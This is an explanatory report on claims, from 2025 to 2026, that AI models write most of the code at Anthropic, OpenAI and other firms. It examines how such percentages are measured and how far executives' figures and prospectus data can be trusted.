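# Claims that AI writes nearly all the code inside AI developers

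## What it means to say that AI wrote the code

Since 2025, several AI developers (companies that train their own frontier AI models) have said that their models write most of the code their staff produce. The most formal version of the claim comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and it amended the filing a week later. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic states in the amended filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of September's contributions to the company's codebase (the shared body of source code it maintains). Anthropic adds that its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing the model's work and less time writing code line by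 line.

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that each version of Claude helps build the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this loop the company's core business plan. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, the tool its own engineers use. The news site Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), relays a trade outlet's remark that the 90% figure also works as advertising for that product.

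Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" attributable to AI. The company told investors that it could reach this threshold imminently, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), but it based the warning on internal estimates and on expectations about future models, not current ones. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect that policymakers will have to decide what developers must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

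The terms AI R&D and recursive self-improvement recur in all of these discussions. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models. Chan and colleagues divide it into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Recursive self-improvement has a strict meaning and a loose one. Fortune (2026), reporting on a June essay from Anthropic, uses the strict meaning, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without humans driving each step. The essay said that AI had not yet reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the loose meaning, the process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI systems. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun at any developer whose models save its researchers time.

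### From task to merged code

Work on a codebase starts with a task, such as fixing a fault, adding a feature or setting up an experiment. A person or an AI system writes a change to accomplish it. The author runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still behaves as intended, and then submits the change for review as a pull request. A server usually runs all the tests again, a practice called continuous integration. A reviewer reads the change and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. If the reviewer approves, the author merges the change into the shared codebase, and it may then be used in a product, a training run or an internal tool.

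Plenty of code is never merged. A researcher who wants to plot a result or rename ten thousand files writes a short script, runs it once and forgets about it. The script may have been essential to the day's work, but it doesn't appear in the record of merged changes.

AI can be used in this process in quite different ways. With autocomplete, the person types in an editor and the model proposes the next few words or lines, which the person accepts with a keystroke or ignores. With chat, the person describes a problem, reads the model's answer and copies whatever looks useful. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such conversational tools, where the user asks and the model responds, from agentic ones, to which the user delegates a task of many steps. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can inspect and edit files and run commands. Given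 a bug report, an agent can look for the cause, write a fix, run the tests, read the error messages and try again before any person looks at the result.

Agents also do work other than writing code. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, describes a recurring routine that fixes continuous integration failures in his pull requests and rebases the changes, which means reapplying them on top of the latest shared code. Another of his routines deletes dead code every day. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, itself a Claude model, checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. However, the programmer Willison notes on his weblog that the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand and leaves more of the product's "outer layers" to automated review.

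A percentage of code written by AI covers only one step in software development. A merged line counts as AI-written whether an engineer specified every detail and checked every character, or an agent found the problem by itself and had another model approve the repair.

### A fraction with four open choices

An AI code share is the amount of code attributed to AI divided by the total amount in a stated body of code, both for the same period. Whoever reports the share has to choose the unit, the numerator, the denominator and the scope, and each choice can change the result a lot.

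AI's share of the code may be measured in lines, commits or pull requests. A commit is a saved set of edits with a short description, and a pull request may hold one commit or dozens. Counting lines makes a generated file of 5,000 lines outweigh a one-line repair that took an engineer two days to find. Counting pull requests treats the two as equal. Anthropic uses the word "contributions" in its prospectus but, as Infobae points out, does not define it there. The word could mean a line, a modification or a set of changes. Anthropic also does not disclose how much of the generated code goes into production without human edits.

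The numerator depends on how much AI involvement is enough for code to count as written by AI. A strict count includes only code that an agent wrote, while a generous one includes everything that a person produced with an AI tool in use, even functions that the person drafted and the model tidied up. The strict count is hard to carry out when authorship is mixed. If an engineer rewrites eight of the fifty lines in an agent's function, somebody has to decide who wrote it. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* describes a tool for customers that uses a generous count. The tool compares records of Claude Code sessions with the commits and pull requests on GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code, and sorts the code into "with" and "without" Claude Code assistance. Anthropic calls the method conservative because it counts code as assisted only where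 there is high confidence that Claude Code was involved. This guards against crediting Claude Code with code it never touched, but it does not separate code that the model wrote from code that it helped with.

The denominator is usually merged code, which has the advantage of being recorded. But it leaves out run-once scripts, which AI writes especially readily. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by an AI safety organisation from autumn 2025, discusses what to count in more detail than most of the companies' own statements do. Redwood Research would exclude code that models generate during their own training, and synthetic data, meaning text or code that a model produces to train other models. Training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, are a borderline case. Redwood Research would exclude those that AI generates procedurally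 in bulk, but include those that an employee might plausibly have built. A developer that doesn't draw such a line could reach almost any percentage, since its models constantly produce code during training.

Scope is the easiest of the four to lose when a figure is repeated. A figure may describe one engineer, one team, one product or the whole company, and the people who talk most about their agents tend to work on the teams that use them most. Anthropic's post on its measuring tool gives a range "across teams" of 70% to 90% of code written with Claude Code assistance. Someone who quotes 90% as the company's figure is applying the top of that range to the whole company.

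### One invented month

In one month, the staff and agents of a hypothetical company merged 100,000 lines of code. Agents wrote 60,000 of those lines, people wrote 20,000 with AI assistance, and people typed the other 20,000 by hand. The company also produced 100,000 lines of scripts that month that nobody merged, and AI wrote 95,000 of them. The merged code came in 500 pull requests, and 450 of those contained some text from an AI model.

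| Basis of the count | AI | Total | AI code share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged lines by agents | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines by agents or with AI assistance | 80,000 | 100,000 | 80% |
| The same, plus unmerged scripts | 175,000 | 200,000 | 87.5% |
| Pull requests with any AI text | 450 | 500 | 90% |

All four percentages are correct. The 90% figure is the weakest evidence of how much code AI wrote, because it counts a pull request in full even if AI wrote only three of its three hundred lines. It is also the figure most likely to appear in a headline. Narrowing the scope could produce an even higher percentage. If one team merged 10,000 of the lines and agents wrote 9,500 of those, that team could truthfully report 95%.

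Redwood Research estimated, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI wrote around 50% of merged lines across Anthropic in autumn 2025, and probably closer to 90% of all code that was "at all useful", including scripts that someone ran once. These estimates are a year old and don't show Anthropic's present level, but they indicate that the choice of denominator can matter as much in practice as it does in the table.

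AI's share of the code a company adds in one month can differ from its share of the whole codebase. Suppose the invented company had 1.9 million lines of code before the month began, 190,000 of them written by agents. After the month's additions it has 2 million, 250,000 of them by agents. Agents then wrote 60% of the new code but only 12.5% of the whole. The Blaze's *Anthropic files IPO paperwork as company jockeys for AI dominance amid losses* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 90% of the company's codebase in September, but Anthropic's claim covers only the code contributed that month. The two shares may be closer at Anthropic than in the invented case, because a company whose output grows quickly soon has more new code than old, but the claim as Rai and others report it includes no figure for the whole codebase.

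The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much work AI saved. Suppose that in the next month the invented company's staff again type 20,000 lines by hand, while agents add 180,000 lines of dashboards and convenience tools that nobody would have paid a person to write. Agents then account for 90% of the merged lines, but the staff type as much as they did without AI. Redwood Research argued on these grounds that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive with a 90% share. A reader commented on the post that this could be true only if the quality of committed code had fallen a great deal, and expected at least a fourfold gain. The percentage alone can't settle the disagreement, because it is compatible with both estimates.

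### Text, engineering and research

"AI wrote the code" can mean that a model produced the program's text. Listeners often take it to mean that AI did the engineering, or even the research the program was written for. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of ordering the training data makes a model better at mathematics. An agent writes the 400 lines that reorder the data, and those lines count toward the AI code share. Engineering also includes deciding where the new code should sit in the existing system, making sure it doesn't slow the training run, launching the run on several thousand chips, and working out why it has stopped. Research includes thinking that the order of the data might matter, choosing this experiment over twenty others that would have used the same chips, and judging whether a two-point gain is real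 or noise. An agent could write all 400 lines while people did everything else. A model could also propose the experiment and a person type the code, in which case the AI code share would be zero.

Anthropic draws part of this distinction in *When AI builds itself*, the June essay that Fortune reported on. The essay counts writing code as one part of engineering, along with setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training of the model. It treats research as a separate category, which covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

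Even within engineering, AI agents' ability varies by task. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single figure for the share of code AI writes averages over these differences, and it leaves out monitoring, which may produce no merged lines.

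In describing its recent models, OpenAI distinguishes who had an idea from who implemented it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, credited people with every idea they identified as central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that AI models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

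## What executives and engineers have said, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's staff had been saying publicly what share of code AI wrote for well over a year before the company included such a figure in its prospectus. They and their counterparts at OpenAI gave these figures on stage, on podcasts and on social media. Few said what unit they were counting, and reporters sometimes specified which code a figure covered when the speaker hadn't.

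| Date | Speaker | Words or figure | Unit | Scope | Left undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | None | None | Whose code |
| June 2025 | Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer | "Over half of our pull requests", "probably over 70%" | Pull requests | Anthropic | How much of a pull request Claude Code must write |
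| June 2025 | Krieger | "I would be shocked if it wasn't 95% plus" | None | Claude Code | Whether anyone had counted |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic" | None | Anthropic | Whether this is a spread across teams or a rough guess |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users" | New code | OpenAI | How much of the users' code Codex wrote |
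| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% is "absolutely true", then "many teams" | None | Anthropic, "not uniformly" | How many teams |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "100% for two+ months now" | Pull requests | His own work | How closely he directed it |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | None | Anthropic | The basis of the figure |
| January 2026 | "roon", a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher | "100%, I don't write code anymore" | None | His own work | What kind of code |
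| January 2026 | An Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% | None | Anthropic | Whether AI-assisted code counts |
| February 2026 | Krieger, by then head of Anthropic Labs | "effectively 100% just Claude writing" | None | "most products" | Which products |
| April 2026 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | From "20% of your code" to "80% of your code" | None | Users of coding agents | Where the numbers come from |
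| May 2026 | Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer | "90%-plus" | None | Anthropic | Whether the code was merged |
| June 2026 | Cherny | "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code" | None | Claude Code | The period |
| July 2026 | A researcher at OpenAI | "I haven't written any code by hand" | None | The speaker's own work | What share of the work was coding |

### The forecast of March 2025

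Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, when his host asked how AI would affect jobs. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he named programming as an area where AI was progressing fastest. He said AI would write 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program was for, decide its overall design and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date in his answer.

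He also didn't say whether he meant all the world's code or only Anthropic's, and the forecast's accuracy depends heavily on which he meant. Later accounts have also tended to drop the "may". *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (The Next Web, 2026) turns the twelve-month possibility into "a target of 100% within months".

### Anthropic's numbers

Krieger gave his first figures on Lenny's Podcast, a show about product management. In the transcript, titled *Mike Krieger*, host Lenny Rachitsky brings up the 90% figure and credits it to an engineering lead at Anthropic. Krieger's own company-wide figure was lower and was for pull requests. He described the 95% figure for Claude Code as a guess and promised to come back with the real number. The podcast's producers still put the host's 90% first among the takeaways on Lenny's Newsletter. They called it the share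 of "Claude's code", which could mean code for the model, the product or everything at the company.

Krieger made two other statements that are more informative than his percentages. He said Anthropic had to redesign its merge queue, the line in which finished changes wait to join the shared codebase, because so many more pull requests were arriving. An engineering team is unlikely to be mistaken about that. He also said Claude Code was Anthropic's largest project in TypeScript, a language common in web development, while most of the company's other code was in Python. High figures for Claude Code are therefore weak evidence about the code that trains models.

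In October 2025 Amodei appeared at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, and claimed that his forecast had come true "within Anthropic". When Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei narrowed the claim to many teams. Some coverage missed this correction. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) reported that AI wrote approximately 90% of the code used within the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported "most teams", although many teams need not be a majority.

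Cherny's claims about his own work are much more specific. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, quotes his posts on X, in which he said he no longer made even small edits by hand. He said he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. If he worked ten hours each day, he averaged one about every 25 minutes, so he can't have spent long checking most of them.

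His claim about the rest of the company is less well supported. Nolan compares his "pretty much 100%" with the spokesperson's 70% to 90%. The spokesperson also put the share of Claude Code's code written by AI at about 90%, lower than Krieger's guess seven months earlier. Either Krieger guessed too high or the two were counting different things.

The 70% to 90% range had hardly changed since June 2025, when Rachitsky quoted it from Anthropic staff. Amodei's three numbers in September span the same range. Anthropic's post on its measuring tool, which counts AI-assisted code, also reports this range across teams. The spokesperson may well have been repeating the figure from that post. If so, the company-wide claim of January 2026 counted all AI-assisted code, and the share of lines that Claude wrote could have been lower.

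Five days after Nolan's article, Krieger said at a Cisco event that Claude was writing effectively all the code for most products. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* treats this as a vindication of Amodei's forecast. But "most products" leaves out some products and may not cover research code or internal infrastructure.

Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that Rao gave his figure on the investment podcast *Invest Like the Best*. Anthropic's June essay put Claude's share of merged code for the same month, May 2026, at more than 80%. The two figures don't strictly conflict, but if Anthropic's records had shown 90%, it would have had little reason to write "more than 80%".

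In June, Cherny told a Fortune conference that he hadn't written code by hand for about eight months, which roughly fits his posts in January. He added that in most Claude Code sessions another Claude does the prompting (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). Several Claude instances review each pull request, and a person still approves it. His "100%" for Claude Code thus covers writing the code and most of the reviewing.

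Amodei has been more careful in writing. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* claims that AI models write "most of the code at major AI companies", which would be true of any share over half.

### OpenAI's numbers

Altman made his remark at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025. In the wording given by techyes' *Sam Altman*, he attributed the new code to Codex users rather than to Codex itself. Those users would include an engineer who asked Codex one question in the morning and wrote code by hand all afternoon. According to VentureBeat's *The most important OpenAI announcement you probably missed at DevDay 2025*, OpenAI reported that 92% of its technical staff used Codex daily. With that many users, Altman's remark would be true even if Codex had written very little of the code, so it describes how widely staff had adopted the tool.

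Brockman's 80% is harder to trace. He gave the figure at AI Ascent, an event for start-up founders and researchers, which Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to April 20. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), the interviewer asks how founders should build their companies. Brockman advises them to lean in because, he says, coding agents went from writing 20% of "your code" to 80% over the course of December. He gives no source for either number, and in that passage he is talking about founders' code, not OpenAI's codebase.

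The Next Web, relying on a Business Insider report, gave the figure as 80% of OpenAI's code. The same article reports that Brockman had used the same two numbers on another podcast earlier in April to describe the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do. Unless he applied the 80% to OpenAI's own code elsewhere, the company-wide claim is a reporter's inference.

Brockman also said it is "hard to know what percent is not" AI-written. According to The Next Web, the 80% could mean that AI tools write 80% of the lines OpenAI commits, or that they play some part, even just a suggestion, in 80% of the coding work. The Next Web says Brockman's remark fits the second meaning better. That seems right, since a company that had counted its lines by author could subtract to find the human share.

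Claims about individual practice are easier to interpret. Nolan quotes roon, who was glad to be rid of programming, which he said had "always sucked". The researcher who spoke on OpenAI's forum in July 2026 had written no code by hand for a couple of months and was using agents to set up tests and find data. That researcher was studying how AI tools spread through OpenAI and the economy. The work involved data analysis, which is very different from writing the code that runs a training job on thousands of chips.

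### High shares at other companies

Many kinds of companies now publish such numbers. Thubron gives the AI-written share of Google's code as 75% in April 2026, up from 50% in late 2025, and Microsoft's as 20% to 30% in some projects. Chime, a consumer finance company, claimed that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months.

Thubron warns that some of these figures refer to new code and others to shipped or AI-assisted code. Even so, Chime's figure suggests that a company can report a very high share without doing any frontier AI research. A high share at Anthropic or OpenAI may also reflect heavy use of a tool that anyone can buy, so by itself it is poor evidence that AI has taken over the research.

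### Ryan Greenblatt's check

Ryan Greenblatt examined the 90% forecast in a Redwood Research post in October 2025, a little over seven months after it was made. He read it charitably, as being about Anthropic's own code, and counted merged lines. By that measure, even a dashboard that nobody would have bothered to build by hand raised AI's share.

Even on those terms, he concluded that the claim was wrong. He estimated a company-wide average of around 50%, with a minority of teams near 90%. Counting throwaway scripts would have raised the average a good deal, but he thought few listeners had understood Amodei to mean such code.

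His sources were Amodei's three statements, an Anthropic employee's claim at The Curve, a conference, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He didn't say how many employees he spoke to or what positions they held, and he cites no internal records. Outsiders therefore can't check the 50% figure, and it might reflect which teams his contacts happened to work on.

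Greenblatt called the employee's claim "straightforwardly false" and the forecast "probably false in a straightforward sense". He was less confident in his 50% figure, which he gave without a range and described as his current understanding.

Greenblatt also estimated how wrong Amodei had been. "Three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months and, by Greenblatt's estimate, about a 65% chance of success within six. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and he thought he would have earned a little over one bit of credit against Amodei, which means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei gave it. If Amodei's words implied a 35% chance of missing the six-month deadline, Greenblatt would have put that chance somewhat above 70%. He now expected the 90% mark to be reached 9 to 15 months after the forecast.

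He said he wouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, but he would believe a precise figure in a system card, the document on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. He asked Anthropic to publish its share of AI-written code in that form and explain how it had measured it.

A developer with over twenty years of experience replied to Redwood Research that even 50% was far too high, and described what looked like AI-generated code in which three quarters of the entry points served no purpose. Another reader found 50% plausible but had often seen small changes with five times as many lines of comments, error handling and tests as of working code. A third said that Claude Code wrote more than 90% of his lines but acted mostly as "a more heavily automated keyboard", and estimated that it did something interesting on its own perhaps 10% of the time.

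One reader imagined a company with nine simple web applications written entirely by AI and one codebase of core algorithms written mostly by people. That company could report that AI wrote 90% of its code, even though people still wrote the code that mattered most to its models. Similarly, an Anthropic employee reportedly told another reader that most of the work happens in the remaining 10%.

### Whether the forecast came true

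If Amodei meant all software, he was wrong. In September 2025, when the six months were up, Palazzolo and Drew wrote in The Information that the prediction hadn't come true. They had asked Claude, which gave the forecast an F and estimated that AI generated 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better evidence supports the same conclusion. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from US programmers on GitHub.

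If he meant that some teams would reach 90%, he was probably right, possibly about the timing too. Greenblatt accepted in October 2025 that a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached that level, and if Krieger's guess was roughly correct, the Claude Code team had done so by June. If every useful script is counted, the whole company might also have been close to 90% by October.

Amodei later defended the forecast by pointing to Anthropic, so it is most naturally read as a claim about merged code across the company. On that reading, it came true about a year late. Greenblatt's estimate and Amodei's "70, 80, 90%" both put the company short of a clear 90% in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, was above 80%, and the prospectus gives more than 90% of contributions for September 2026, eighteen months after it. If "contributions" means roughly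 the same as "merged code", Anthropic passed 90% between those two months. Greenblatt's revised window closed in June 2026, so his prediction may also have been slightly too early.

The second half of the forecast, that AI "may" write essentially all code within twelve months, is hard to prove wrong because Amodei offered it only as a possibility. By March 2026 it had come true for Cherny and, by Krieger's account, for most of Anthropic's products. It had not come true for the industry, and figures from before and after that date suggest that it had not for Anthropic as a whole. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it. Its *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had erred only in oversimplifying.

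Some critics reject lines of code as a measure. In a forum thread titled *Dario Amodei*, one reader graded the forecast "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Another replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of how much code there is, and probably what Amodei had in mind. Amodei's later comments support the second reader.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel argued to Amodei that a share of lines doesn't measure productivity, because compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that a computer runs. Amodei agreed. He maintained that his forecast had come true at Anthropic and among many of its customers, but called it "a very weak criterion".

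He then ranked the milestones that people confuse with it. The first is AI writing 90% of the lines of code, and the second is AI writing 100%. The third is AI doing 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up clusters of machines, testing features and writing memos, and the fourth is AI doing 100% of today's tasks. The fifth is a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Nearly all the claims that Anthropic and OpenAI staff made about code in 2025 and 2026 concern the first two milestones, and the list doesn't include research.

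### How far to trust a spoken figure

Cherny, roon and the researcher on OpenAI's forum know whether they still type code, and their colleagues would notice if they were making it up. Their statements are good evidence that someone at an AI developer can work for months without writing code by hand. But all three are enthusiasts, and Cherny built the tool in question, so their habits don't show what a typical engineer or researcher does.

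An executive who gives a figure for the whole company is usually passing on an impression. Krieger admitted this, and Amodei's range in September spanned twenty percentage points. These executives also have reasons to prefer a high number. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex. Greenblatt noted that Amodei had a forecast to defend and an interest in making AI progress look fast. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI justifies its enormous spending partly with claims like Brockman's.

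The statements deserve more weight than advertising, since Krieger volunteered a lower figure than his host's and Amodei corrected himself when Benioff pressed him. But they run high. Anthropic has twice given an official figure at about the time one of its staff gave a spoken one. In January 2026 the official figure was 70% to 90%, while Cherny said "pretty much 100%", and for May it was more than 80%, while Rao said "90%-plus". Until the company publishes its own count for a given month, it is safer to assume that the share is somewhat lower than its staff say on stage.

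## Counts from the companies' own records

Every merged change leaves a record of what it added and when, so a company can, in principle, look up how much of its code AI wrote. Anthropic published figures from its records in January, June, October and November 2026. The figures rose over the year, but Anthropic also changed what it was counting.

| Period | AI code share | What the share covers | Code volume | Compared with |
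| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% across teams | Code written with Claude Code assistance | 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day | An undated period with less use of Claude Code |
| May 2026 (share), second quarter (volume) | More than 80% | Merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | 8 times the lines merged per engineer per day | 2024 |
| September 2026 (share), third quarter (volume) | More than 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase | More than 45 times the code contributed per engineer per day | 2024 |

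The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of two new models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes it as more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic used nearly the same words for May, so these two months are the safest to compare. In about six months, the share of merged code that Anthropic credits to Claude went from above 80% to above 90%. The November wording also makes it more likely that "contributions" in the prospectus means merged code.

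### Assisted code and pull requests

Anthropic published its January figures in the post that launched its measuring tool for customers. The 67% increase in merged pull requests came "as Claude Code adoption has increased internally". Anthropic didn't give a start date for the comparison, so readers can't tell whether the increase took three months or a year.

Anthropic called pull requests an incomplete measure of how fast developers work, but a close proxy for shipping features and fixing bugs. Counting pull requests has an advantage over counting lines, because an agent can't raise the count by writing more code than a change needs. But it can raise the count by splitting one change into five, and engineers have less reason to bundle small fixes together when agents prepare the pull requests.

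The 67% rise in merged pull requests is far smaller than the eightfold rise in lines of code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter. Better models probably explain some of the difference, and longer pull requests may explain some too. If the two baselines were the same and engineers were still merging 1.67 times as many pull requests as before, the average pull request would have been almost five times as long.

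### How Anthropic credits a line to Claude

The most useful definition of any company's code share is in a footnote to *When AI builds itself*, the essay that Anthropic published in June and updated in September. Anthropic defines "more than 80%" as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. Rao's "90%-plus" and the official figure for the same month have different denominators, so both can be right.

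Anthropic describes the official count as conservative for two reasons. The software that traces merged lines back to Claude has gaps, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person typed. Ordinary programming tools produce a lot of this material, such as long files listing the exact version of every library a program uses. The remaining 20% or less is therefore not a measure of the share that people wrote.

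The software might also overstate Claude's share by counting every line of a function as Claude's when an engineer rewrote part of it. Anthropic doesn't explain in the June essay how it handles mixed authorship.

Anthropic puts Claude's share of its code in the "low single digits" before the company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. But it also says that staff in those years were asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying them into their editors. Software that looks for an agent's work would probably miss this pasted code, so some of the rise from a few percent to more than 80% may have occurred because AI-written code became easier to trace. This can't explain much of the rise, because pasting snippets by hand is slow and couldn't have produced anything like today's volume.

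Anthropic also said that many of its staff believed Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although staff didn't fully agree. Quality affects the count because when someone soon has to replace a line, the total includes both the original and its replacement.

### Eight times the code per engineer

Anthropic gives two different baselines for the eightfold increase in the same essay. Near the beginning, it says its engineers on average ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Later, it says the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

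The two are unlikely to be exactly equal. According to the essay, lines merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so any average that includes 2025 is higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 was twice that of 2024, for example, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and 8 times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also published the essay before the second quarter ended, so the original figure can't have covered the whole quarter.

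The timing of the climb suggests that the tools caused it. Anthropic dates the first upturn to when Claude began to run code instead of suggesting it for someone to copy, and the second to 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that each person's output rose as that person adopted new AI tools. Hiring faster programmers therefore can't explain the whole rise, though adoption also coincided with better models and more experience.

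Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that 8 times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, but agents can still write more code than a task requires.

Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times less common in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have lived with the errors, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would overstate their benefit, though they were evidently useful.

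Code output has also grown sharply outside the companies that train frontier models. In another footnote, Anthropic notes that GitHub had about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the 2025 pace. These figures cover all GitHub users and count commits instead of lines, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But they suggest that much of the growth Anthropic saw was also occurring wherever people used coding agents.

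### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic reported that its volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. According to Business Standard's description of the amended filing, this figure is a daily average over the whole quarter. The share of more than 90% covers only September.

The prospectus figures come with less explanation than those in the June essay, and Anthropic does not define "contribution." According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it calculates several operating metrics from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. The 90% comes from those internal records. The cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

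A prospectus deserves more trust than an interview because US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in a registration statement. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to check that some internal count supports the words "more than 90%", but much less reason to make sure that outsiders could tell what was counted.

Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If the number of engineers grew in proportion, the company as a whole was adding code at about 250 times its 2024 rate. Infobae cites an analysis from the website Anima, which pointed out that the prospectus figures don't prove that Claude caused the company's growth or that human engineers are unnecessary. The hiring supports the second point, because a company that no longer needed engineers would be unlikely to have expanded its staff more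 than fivefold.

### The price of Claude's work compared with payroll

Anthropic also told investors how much its own use of Claude would cost at the prices it charges customers. In April 2026, this amount exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses for the first time. Between January and September, it grew more than 250-fold.

The comparison doesn't measure whether Claude now does more work than the staff. Customer prices presumably include a profit margin, so running Claude probably costs Anthropic less than the stated value. The payroll figure excludes pay in shares, which can be a large part of what an AI developer pays its engineers. The value also covers every department, including use by salespeople and by agents that run experiments, process training data or try something that fails.

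The growth is more informative than the comparison with payroll. A 250-fold increase in eight months is about one doubling a month. If growth was steady, use was worth around 30 times as much in September as in April, when its value first passed payroll. But growth may have been uneven, for example with a jump early in the year and a slower rise afterwards.

Code can't have grown nearly as fast. Volume per engineer averaged 45 times its 2024 level in the third quarter, but it was already above the 2024 level in January, so it rose less than 45-fold between January and the third quarter. Anthropic was therefore using much more of Claude's time for each merged line. Agents may have been testing and checking their changes more thoroughly, doing more work that isn't code, working less efficiently, or using more expensive models. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations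 apply.

### Do the share and the volume fit together?

Anthropic's figures for the AI code share and the volume per engineer together give an upper limit on how much code people still write. Suppose an average engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, a number chosen for easy arithmetic. In the second quarter of 2026, the same engineer would have merged 800 lines a day. If Claude wrote at least 80% of them, people wrote at most 160, which is more than the 100 merged in 2024. In the third quarter, the engineer would have merged 4,500 lines a day, of which people wrote at most 450.

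If the volume of code merged per engineer is V times its 2024 level and AI's share is s, the code not credited to AI is V(1 − s) times the 2024 volume. For this not to exceed the 2024 volume, s must be at least 1 − 1/V.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume per engineer, 2024 = 1 | 8 | 45 |
| Reported AI code share | More than 80% | More than 90% |
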